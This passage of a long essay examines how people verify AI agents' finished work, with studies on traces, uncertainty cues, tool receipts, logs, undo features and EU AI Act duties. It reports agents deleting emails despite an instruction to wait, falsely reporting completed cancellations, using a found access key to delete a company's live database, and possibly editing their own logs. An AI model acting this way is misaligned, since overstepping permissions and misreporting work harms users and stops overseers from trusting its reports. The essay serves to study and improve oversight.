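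False reports of completed work cause a similar problem. In the pizza order described earlier, the participant believed an account that didn't match the cart. A false report misleads the user just as much when the agent didn't intend to deceive. For example, an agent that has pressed "cancel" may write "I have cancelled your subscription" because that is what normally follows, even if the company still requires the user to confirm.

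Even researchers have trouble keeping an agent's claims out of their measurements. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the model that judged whether a task was complete could accept the agent's closing message as evidence if it explicitly reported the outcome. The judge had to check claims such as "this is the cheapest option" against the facts where the environment supplied them. The overall completion rate of 92.2% could therefore include some work that agents reported but did not do. A person who checked 100 completion verdicts agreed with all of them, which suggests that such cases were rare. The study did not publish a separate rate of false reports.

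The researchers were stricter about what agents had sent or written, telling the judge to rely first on copies of the finished files and on records made by the email program or other service, and less on the agent's closing message. Software can compare an agent's claims with these records, but a user who has only the closing message can't.

### Why an admission proves little

After the deletions, Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval. According to SmarterArticles, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". If the instruction had disappeared when the software condensed her mail, the agent no longer had it while deleting the emails and so did not knowingly break it, though its answer reads like a confession that it did.

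Yue's question had put the instruction back into the agent's context. A model writes its answer from that context, which now included the rule, evidence of the deletions and a message from an upset user. An apology was the natural continuation whether the agent had ignored the rule or no longer had it in context when it deleted the files. It might have written much the same thing if she had accused it of breaking a rule she had never given.

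The model also can't look back at how it made the decision. It writes a plausible explanation from whatever text remains in its context, much as an outsider would. The studies of hidden reasoning described earlier found that even the reasoning a model writes before it answers often leaves out what influenced the answer. An explanation it writes an hour later, after the software has condensed the record, is even less reliable.

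The two causes need different remedies. If the agent lost the instruction, the developer should change how the software condenses long tasks, for example by always carrying over the user's limits in full. If the agent had the instruction and ignored it, the developer would have to change the model instead. To find out which happened, someone would need to see the exact text in the model's context when it made the first deletion. An apology can't provide that text, and it doesn't make a repeat less likely unless somebody also changes a stored instruction or a permission.

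An admission is more useful when it concerns a specific fact. Zhang and colleagues told their judge that if an agent said it had included a certain item in a message, the judge should treat that statement as strong evidence, even when the other records were cut short. A user can't check an admission like "I should have asked you first." But if the agent writes "I also deleted the folder called Taxes," the user can open the trash and see whether the folder is there.

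## Checking finished work

Checking a whole task takes more work than looking in the trash for one deleted folder. Suppose the inbox agent finishes with the message "I archived 400 newsletters and cancelled your unused video subscription." To verify this, the user has to:

- recall what they asked for, including the instruction to leave the school's emails alone
- find the agent's assumptions, such as how it decided that the video service was unused
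- compare the message with the actual inbox and the account page
- notice what the agent didn't do, for example that it never looked for subscriptions billed through an app store

An agent's final report helps least with omissions, because the agent can't list what it overlooked. Even the work it did is hard to reconstruct from the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the final reports of coding agents, and it could recover about a fifth of the logged actions. Reports on sessions that people later had to correct were no less detailed than the others, so a more detailed report was not a sign of better work.

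Agents also check their own work, but this doesn't replace the user's check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten coding agents almost always tried to verify their finished solutions. Many errors remained, and the agents repaired only about half of those they detected.

### Checks that could not have found the error

People often check an agent's work in ways that would give the same result whether the work was right or wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic tests did not catch. Participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions.

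They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each check got:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
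| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the planted defect made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. For the inbox task, a similarly targeted test is to search the archive for the school's name instead of only checking that the inbox looks tidy.

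Participants spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were relevant, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

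An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a hidden or obvious defect, which probably made participants more suspicious than everyday users would be.

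### Three studies of one agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, the browser agent described earlier. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and had the full trace, including the plan, a description of each action and screenshots. They could also step in and correct the agent. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, they ended with a wrong result in:

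- 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket
- 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes

In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items but the basket held two. On the recipe site, the agent usually didn't scroll down to a section whose heading was visible on the screen. Nothing in its list of recipes showed that others were missing. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed.

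For the second study, the researchers condensed the trace by hand into three displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design was a short written account with links to screenshots. The specification design listed the assumptions behind the answer and marked each of the task's requirements as met or not. Participants judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong.

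| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each design was tested on its own three tasks, so the specification may have done best because the errors in its tasks were easier to find. It was also the slowest design, and participants went back to the original trace more often because they found the specification's list hard to connect to what the agent had done. But it was the only design that showed what the agent had failed to find.

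The third study therefore combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot, and icons marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display | Effect size (g) |
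|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Average time when an error was found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Going by the published averages, participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because participants accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display.

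A sample of 12 is too small to show how large these effects are. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made judgments moderately worse or much better. The interval for time also includes zero. The interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88 and may be too narrow, because it treats the 22 missed errors as independent although some came from the same people. The studies are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes people make than of how often they make them.

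The marked requirements may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers made them by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Participants who saw the tick were seeing the same unreliable statement twice, and could have mistaken the repetition for confirmation.

### When the process looks reasonable

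In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

An agent's process looks reasonable even in most failed runs. An agent can visit the right website, search for the right thing and compare the right prices, but read one number from the wrong row. A summary of its steps would be the same as for a correct run. Suppose 80% of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of successful runs and 90% of failed ones. Seeing a reasonable process should then raise a user's confidence from 80% to only about 81%. Seeing an unreasonable process should change the user's confidence more, lowering it to about 67%.

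People also tend to check the parts that are easiest to check. In the third study, many participants checked the arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshots, and missed an error elsewhere. For example, the sum can be right even if the agent started from the wrong ticket price.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared five levels of transparency, with 25 people at each. Participants judged whether a model's answers to eight science and maths problems were correct. They were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned $0.25 for each correct judgment. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how well participants told right answers from wrong ones.

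| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% | 0.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.6 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.4 |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

The figures only partly support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones than those who saw only the answer. People who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, but each group had only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance. Participants in every group were poor at judging the answers.

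However, their impressions of the reasoning were a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgments were correct less often in the first case (56%, compared with 67%). These participants had little except the text to check, whereas someone checking a cancellation can open the account page.

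### Comparing one source with another

Seeing an agent's process can help people judge its finished work when they check the process against other information. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested Trace2Flow, which turns an agent's finished run into a graph of connected steps. Users can open any step to see its input and output. Twenty people who used agents every week watched replays of office tasks and judged whether the agent had completed them correctly. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

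Every run in the experiment contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show whether people with the graph would also reject more correct work. But many participants who caught errors could point to the part of the graph that had revealed them. In one task, the agent was supposed to save a full list of books, plus separate sheets for fiction and non-fiction. One participant noticed the omission because the graph had only two branches, and said, "There should be a third branch."

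When an agent sent two groups of articles to the wrong places, five of six people caught the error with the graph and one of six without it. The graph helped much less when the mistake was inside a step. When an agent accepted a job candidate's fictional address as European, three of six people caught the error with the graph and two of six without it. This may be why the flowchart did so badly in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The study's tasks depended on details, such as which version of a dog's genome was current in May 2020, and a chart of the agent's actions would look much the same if the agent had used the wrong version.

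People who compared sources, for example by checking the request against the output, judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the agent's output were right in 1 of 10, and the two who looked only at the graph were both wrong. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so comparing sources may not account for the whole difference.

### Uncertainty cues

A product can also mark the parts of an answer that the model is least sure of, so that users know what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty cues. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. Participants could follow links and search the web before they decided.

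None of the cues made people more accurate. Accuracy was 66% without cues and between 62% and 65% with them, and the differences were not statistically significant. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% without cues. Those who saw a score for each step searched the web for about 25% of questions instead of 34%, and opened fewer links. They searched more often when the AI was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%), so the scores may have helped them skip some unnecessary checks, but they may also have relied on the scores instead of checking.

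The scores came from GPT-4o mini, an old model, and more accurate scores might work better. But a finished action, unlike a medical answer, can often be checked directly. When an agent reports "I cancelled your subscription", a confidence score is at best an estimate of whether the subscription has ended, while the account page shows whether it has.

### Matching claims to tool receipts

Software can do some of the comparing for the user. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that checks an agent's claims against records of its tool calls. It works as follows:

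1. The model requests a tool call, and the software around it carries out the call.
2. The software writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as senders or prices. The receipt also contains hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that change if the data changes.
3. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge one.
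4. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's number. It writes its answer and labels each claim by where it came from, such as a tool's output, an inference or an outside source.
5. The software looks up the receipt for each claim. If the agent claims to have found three emails, the receipt must show three results. If it claims to have found none, the receipt must show zero. For an inference, the software checks only that the facts behind it exist.
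6. The user sees the answer with a trust level, from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented agent responses, 1,200 of which contained a planted false claim. The system detected 91% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses. It added about 12 milliseconds to each response.

| Planted false claim | Detected |
|---|---|
| The agent cites a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
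| It reports no results when there were some | 91.3% |
| It gets a fact wrong | 89.1% |
| It gets a number of results wrong | 87.6% |
| It presents an inference as a fact | 82.3% |
| It cites a source it never opened | 78.4% |

The six types were equally common, so the overall rate should be their average, 87%, not 91%. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones such as a changed number. If false claims are rare, most warnings will be mistaken. For example, if 20 of 1,000 reports contained a false claim, the system would flag about 18 of those and 39 of the correct reports.

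The signature also protects less than it should. According to Basu's text, changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the published formula leaves out both that number and the key facts. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change either without invalidating it. The model can't do this, and a developer could fix it by signing the whole receipt.

A more basic limit is that a receipt shows only what the tool returned. The claim "I cancelled your subscription" can match its receipt but still be false if the company needs the user to confirm by email. Basu acknowledges that the system can't detect faulty reasoning or incorrect data from a tool, and that it may miss a misleading paraphrase. When the agent skips a step and doesn't mention it, the system also has no claim or receipt to compare.

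A tool's output can mislead an agent even when nothing in it is false. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes an archive search that began its output with "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 documents matched, because it fetched at most 20. An agent could then report that the archive held 20 documents, and a receipt showing the search output would appear to confirm this. In Jeffries's test, three AI verifiers checked each of 30 false answers based on incomplete outputs like this one, and they accepted the answer in all 90 checks. When the tool's output stated its limits, for example "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents", they rejected the answer in all 90. An inbox agent whose search stops at 50 emails needs similar wording in the search output, or it may report that it has archived every newsletter when some remain.

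Using a model to judge claims that simple rules can't settle introduces new errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried this and compared the model's verdicts on 99 claims with a human reader's. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims for which the human found no support in the log, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

### A final report for the inbox task

An agent's final report should let the user check the most important things quickly. It should start with the current state and link directly to the pages that confirm it, such as the account page or the messages themselves, rather than to the agent's explanation. It should also distinguish "I looked and found nothing" from "I didn't look", because users otherwise can't tell which happened.

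Here is what the inbox agent could write if the video company still needs the user to confirm the cancellation:

| Part | What the user reads | What the link opens |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Your video subscription is still active. To finish cancelling, click the link the company emailed you at 14:12. Otherwise it will charge you £7.99 on 1 July. | The account page and the company's email |
| Outcome | I archived 394 of the 400 messages on the list you approved. | The archived messages, sorted by sender |
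| Exceptions | I left six messages in your inbox because they may be personal. | The six messages |
| Assumptions | I took the video service to be the unused one because your inbox shows no sign of use since spring. I could not see whether you watch it on your television. | The service's viewing history |
| Not done | I searched only your email. I did not look for subscriptions that you pay for through your phone. | The phone's list of subscriptions |

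The software can fill in the numbers from its own records and read the subscription's status from the account page after the agent presses "cancel". The model has to write the assumptions and the list of things not done, so these may be incomplete. Some participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspected that assumptions were missing when a display listed few or none. The display should therefore not mark a short list with a green tick or the word "verified".

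Nobody has tested this particular report, and its list of assumptions resembles the display that made people more confident without helping them catch more errors. A test would need to include reports with a wrong assumption or a missing item and count how often users noticed the problem.

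## Keeping logs and making actions reversible

A user may discover a mistake weeks after reading the agent's final report, for example when a bank statement shows another £7.99 payment to the video company. By then the live display is gone, and the report contains only what the agent chose to mention. A log lets the user check what happened when the agent pressed "cancel".

A trace shows users a selection of what the agent did, and the product can shorten it at any time. When Claude Code cut its display to lines such as "Read 3 files", the file names remained in a session file on the user's computer. According to Pearce's *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*, these session files contain every prompt, every file the model has read or edited, and every tool call with its result.

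A useful log entry for the cancellation could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 24 June, 14:11:52 |
| Instruction in force | "Cancel the unused subscription. Ask me before any change to a payment." |
| Tool and arguments | Browser: click "Cancel" on the video company's account page |
| Result | The page reads "Check your email to finish cancelling". Status: active |
| Approved by | The user, at 14:11:40, from a prompt showing the company and the price |
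| How to undo it | Nothing to undo yet. Once the user clicks the emailed link, rejoining costs £10.99 a month |

The result field shows that the user never clicked the link, which explains the unexpected payment. The approval field shows whether the user, a standing rule or an automated check allowed the action. The instruction field could have shown whether Summer Yue's agent still had the order to wait. To fill in that field properly, the software has to record what the model received, which may differ from what the user typed. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's session files can include the standing instructions and instruction files that the software sent with the user's messages.

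### Who can change, keep and read a log

The software around the agent should write the log. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also calls for the agent's environment to log its activity automatically. But an agent that doesn't write the log may still be able to alter it. Claude Code keeps its session files as unencrypted text in the user's home folder, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. An agent that can run commands with the user's full permissions could edit or delete its own record, either deliberately or by accident while cleaning up files.

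A safer design sends each entry to a separate store that the agent can add to but not change. The software can also put a hash of the previous entry into each new one, so that altering or removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes at a point a checker can find. This exposes tampering but doesn't prevent it, and it works only if someone keeps a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, because a person who controls the whole file could rebuild the chain.

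Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days by default. Willison (2025) called this a "nasty default behavior" and recommended a setting that postpones deletion for 274 years. Anthropic keeps its own copy of individual users' session data for five years if they let it use the data to improve its models, and for 30 days if they don't. Some business customers have an agreement under which Anthropic stores nothing unless its systems flag a policy violation, in which case it may keep the session for up to two years. A user with default settings could therefore lose a record that the company still has.

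### An audit of 6,852 sessions

Issue 42796, posted on Claude Code's GitHub page in early April 2026, is a complaint, based on stored logs, that the tool had become worse at complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies the person who filed it as Stella Laurenzo of AMD. The logs belonged to another developer, benvanik, though many accounts also credit Laurenzo with the analysis. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) published the text of the complaint and explained that Claude had written it from benvanik's data.

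The data covered 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April. The main results were:

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

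Ordinary performance tests can miss a change like this. *The Claude Code Nerf*, a blog post about the case, says Anthropic's tests missed an earlier decline in 2025 because Claude often recovers from single mistakes and still finishes the task. The logs recorded the steps Claude took along the way. The post also notes that users of ChatGPT or Cursor could not have done this audit, because those products keep session data on their companies' servers.

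According to the figures, the agent's behaviour changed, but so did the work. In February benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a program. By early March he was running five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. Newer projects may need more writing and less reading. There is also less data for the early period, with roughly 1,200 edits compared with 15,000 in the last column.

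Some of the report's most striking numbers are unreliable. A script that benvanik wrote to catch Claude stopping early or disowning faults was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But benvanik added each phrase the script looks for in response to a particular incident, so the script may not have existed during the earlier, good weeks. The report also counts 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February. But it lists 5,608 user prompts for February and only 1,498 requests. A prompt normally leads to at least one request, so most of February's requests are probably missing from the count.

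### What the audit could not see

January, the month benvanik remembered as good, would have been the best comparison, but logs were kept only briefly and just a summary of that month survived. The report says Claude deleted the January logs, which probably refers to the automatic clean-up. In the discussion under bcherny's reply, the report's author wrote that people who had neither backed up their logs nor changed the retention setting had only their memories.

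Hidden reasoning left a different gap in the files. All the reasoning text was visible until 4 March and none was after 12 March, so 10,725 of the 17,871 reasoning blocks were empty. Each block still had a signature, a string of code. In the 7,146 blocks that also had text, the signature's length closely tracked the text's length (r = 0.971). The report used the signatures to estimate that a typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, and to 600 after the text disappeared.

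This was an ingenious workaround, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the estimate. McCanna explains in a blog post on extended thinking that the signature contains the model's reasoning in encrypted form, that Anthropic holds the key, and that any text the user sees is a summary. McCanna advises readers to know this before promising anyone an audit trail. The estimate also assumes that the relationship between signatures and text stayed the same after the text disappeared.

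If the estimate is right, it undermines the report's headline, which links the decline to the hiding of the text. Most of the fall in both reasoning and reading came before Anthropic hid any text.

Cherny replied that when Claude analysed the files, it might have wrongly taken missing text as a sign that thinking was missing too. He named two possible causes of a real drop, the lower default effort and the change on 9 February that let the model decide how long to think. He suggested raising the effort. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo answered that the team had already been using maximum effort without success.

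Cherny then read five sessions that users had sent in and reported that every request in them had asked for high effort, but the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number. On the turns with deep reasoning, it had been correct. Anthropic could see this from its own records, while users had no direct measure of how much the model had thought. benvanik asked the company to publish the amount of reasoning for each response even if it hid the text, which would let users spot turns without reasoning and give competitors nothing to copy.

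Later in April, Anthropic traced users' complaints to the three changes described earlier. It said that it never deliberately degrades its models and had at first struggled to tell the reports from normal variation in feedback. This confirmed that users had noticed a real problem, but the three changes don't explain the decline in benvanik's logs, which started in February. The lower default did not apply to someone who had chosen maximum effort, the memory bug began on 26 March, and the word limit came after the data ended. Letting the model decide how long to think fits the date better, although the report's author said they had turned that off too.

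### Finding the line that matters

The sessions in the audit averaged about 34 tool calls. At ten seconds per call, reading one session would take nearly six minutes, and reading them all would take 652 hours. Because benvanik had Claude do the counting, the model being investigated also analysed the evidence. This is less of a problem for the counts, which a simple script can repeat, than for the report's explanations of why they changed.

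A log therefore needs search and summary features. Someone whose agent manages their inbox should be able to find every action that spent money, deleted something or happened without their approval. Ordinary software can run these searches using the log's tool, result and approval fields. A model can help with vaguer questions, such as "why did the school's email disappear?", if each statement in its answer links to the log entry that supports it.

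Search also makes undo more precise. If the agent archived 394 newsletters and the user archived 50 other messages the same day, an "undo" button needs the log's list to restore only the agent's 394.

### Ways to undo an action

Products use four main methods, and each fails in its own way:

| Method | How it works | In the inbox task | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The software copies the data before or after a change | A copy of the mail folders from before the tidy-up | Anything outside the copied data |
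| Version control | The system keeps a history of saved versions | Earlier versions of the sorting rules | Changes between saved versions |
| Delay | The software waits before it carries out an action | A reply sits in the outbox for ten minutes | Anything the user notices after the delay |
| Compensating action | A new action offsets the old one | Rejoining the video service | The old price, or the time without the service |

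Claude Code takes a snapshot before each user prompt and keeps the 100 most recent, normally for about 30 days. The user can restore the code, the conversation or both. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that snapshots cover only edits made with the agent's file-editing tools, and that they leave out most edits by subagents. If the agent runs a command that deletes a folder, the user can't restore it from a snapshot. Anthropic advises people to keep using version control as well.

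Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a coding agent that saves the project's files after every edit and every command. It says users can let the agent move fast and roll back mistakes instead of reviewing each change carefully before approving it, and that the "cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero." That is reasonable for a bad edit the user notices soon, but restoring the project's files doesn't recall an email the agent sent or remove a charge from a bank card.

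Users can sometimes recover files an agent has deleted from a backup that is separate from the agent. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude had deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes during a seemingly harmless job. Baude recovered them through Dropbox, a file storage service.

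### A deletion without an undo

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, the hosting company, gives its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to that account, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. It found an access key on the user's computer and sent a delete command to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to control the service.

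Railway's website would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted the data immediately. The key also gave access to everything in the account, because Railway's set-up process had not made it obvious how to choose a narrower one. The deletion made the backups look unavailable, but Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups. It then gave the API the same 48-hour delay. Abdelwahab shows in a post how the new software marks data for deletion, calculates a deadline and waits.

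Railway documented that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. An employee also said this in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, where a customer asked for help after deleting a database through the same API on 13 April. But agents mostly use the API, so an undo feature that works only on the website protects people and leaves out agents.

Even the repaired version has limits. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had run a command inside a database that erased its contents. The respondent called this a very different scenario from the PocketOS case, in which the agent had deleted the storage itself. Both look like lost data to the customer, so a product should state, at the point where the user relies on its undo, which actions the undo covers.

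### How much trust a reversible action needs

Some effects of an agent's actions can't be undone. A recipient can't unread a private message, and changing a stolen password doesn't recover what the thief copied with it. Reading can also be irreversible if the agent passes on what it read. Other effects become permanent after a time, as a purchase does when its refund period ends.

Syed and colleagues sort uses of agents into four tiers of risk, partly by whether people can repair the damage. They put healthcare and legal systems in the top tier, and code deployment and financial accounts in the one below, as "significant but recoverable". But in the PocketOS case, a command in one of these recoverable fields had no undo, so developers need to classify each action separately instead of sorting whole fields.

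When undo works, a user can accept a less reliable agent. The average loss per task is roughly:

expected loss = failure rate × (share noticed in time × cost of undoing + share not noticed in time × full loss)

Suppose wrongly deleting an important email costs the user £100 if the email is gone for good and £2 in time if they restore it. Suppose also that the user is willing to lose £1 per task on average.

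| Situation | Average loss per mistake | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No undo | £100.00 | 1.0% |
| Undo, 20% of mistakes noticed in time | £80.40 | 1.2% |
| Undo, 80% of mistakes noticed in time | £21.60 | 4.6% |

Undo barely helps a user who seldom notices mistakes. The length of the delay before an action becomes permanent matters for the same reason. Forty-eight hours is probably enough for a company whose website has gone down, but someone who looks for an old tax email once a year would need much longer.

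### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In the version adopted in 2024, four articles matter most here:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much.
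- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- **Article 26** places a similar six-month duty on organisations that use the system. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A company that used a coding agent's default 30-day retention period in such a system would have to extend it. Also, exercising the right to reverse an output may not undo its effects. For example, a person can overturn a decision to reject a job applicant after somebody else has taken the job.

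These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. The date for systems built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

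Even then, these duties won't cover many consumer agents, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications but not tidying a private inbox. The Act's duties for organisations that use AI also don't apply to people who use it for personal, non-professional activities. General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same product can sort job applications and tidy an inbox. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

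Technical standards for agent logs are less settled than the legal duties. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing a general standard for logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes standard names for the log fields that record model requests and tool calls. A shared format lets a company search the logs of several agents together. In 2025 OpenTelemetry treated recording a tool's arguments as optional because they can contain sensitive information. A log without them could show that the agent pressed a button but not whose subscription it cancelled.

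### Private data, unread logs and false comfort

A more complete log can do more damage if the wrong person gets hold of it. If Claude Code reads a password from a file or a command prints one, the password goes into the session file as plain text. An inbox agent's log could also contain messages from friends and colleagues who never agreed to have them recorded. Anthropic suggests blocking access to password files, keeping session files for less time, or turning them off, but the last two would also make an audit like benvanik's impossible.

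Designers can reduce this conflict by keeping some parts of each log entry longer than others. The software could delete the text of emails after a few weeks and keep the time, tool, target and approval for a year. The shorter record would still show which subscription the agent cancelled and who approved it, but not whether the agent had misread a receipt. A user who disputes an action therefore needs a way to save the full entry before the email text is deleted.

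Few people are likely to read either version. Pearce believes most users have never opened a session file, though this is only an impression. Logs that most users never read can still be useful, because one person's audit can reveal a fault that affects everyone. Anthropic said that users made its repairs possible by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples. But this depends on unusually determined users, and it does little for someone whose agent made a mistake that affected no one else.

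A log or an undo button can also make people less careful before they approve an action. Cline presents this as a benefit, but it is one only if users check afterwards, and the studies of finished work suggest that they often miss errors even when the evidence is in front of them. Researchers could measure the effect by planting errors, telling only half the users that they can undo everything, and comparing how many errors each group catches before the deadline.

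Products can reduce the problem by having software check the log when people don't. After the inbox task, it could compare every payment, deletion and sent message with the user's approvals and report any the user hadn't approved. It could also warn the user the day before an undo period ends, with a short list of what will become permanent.
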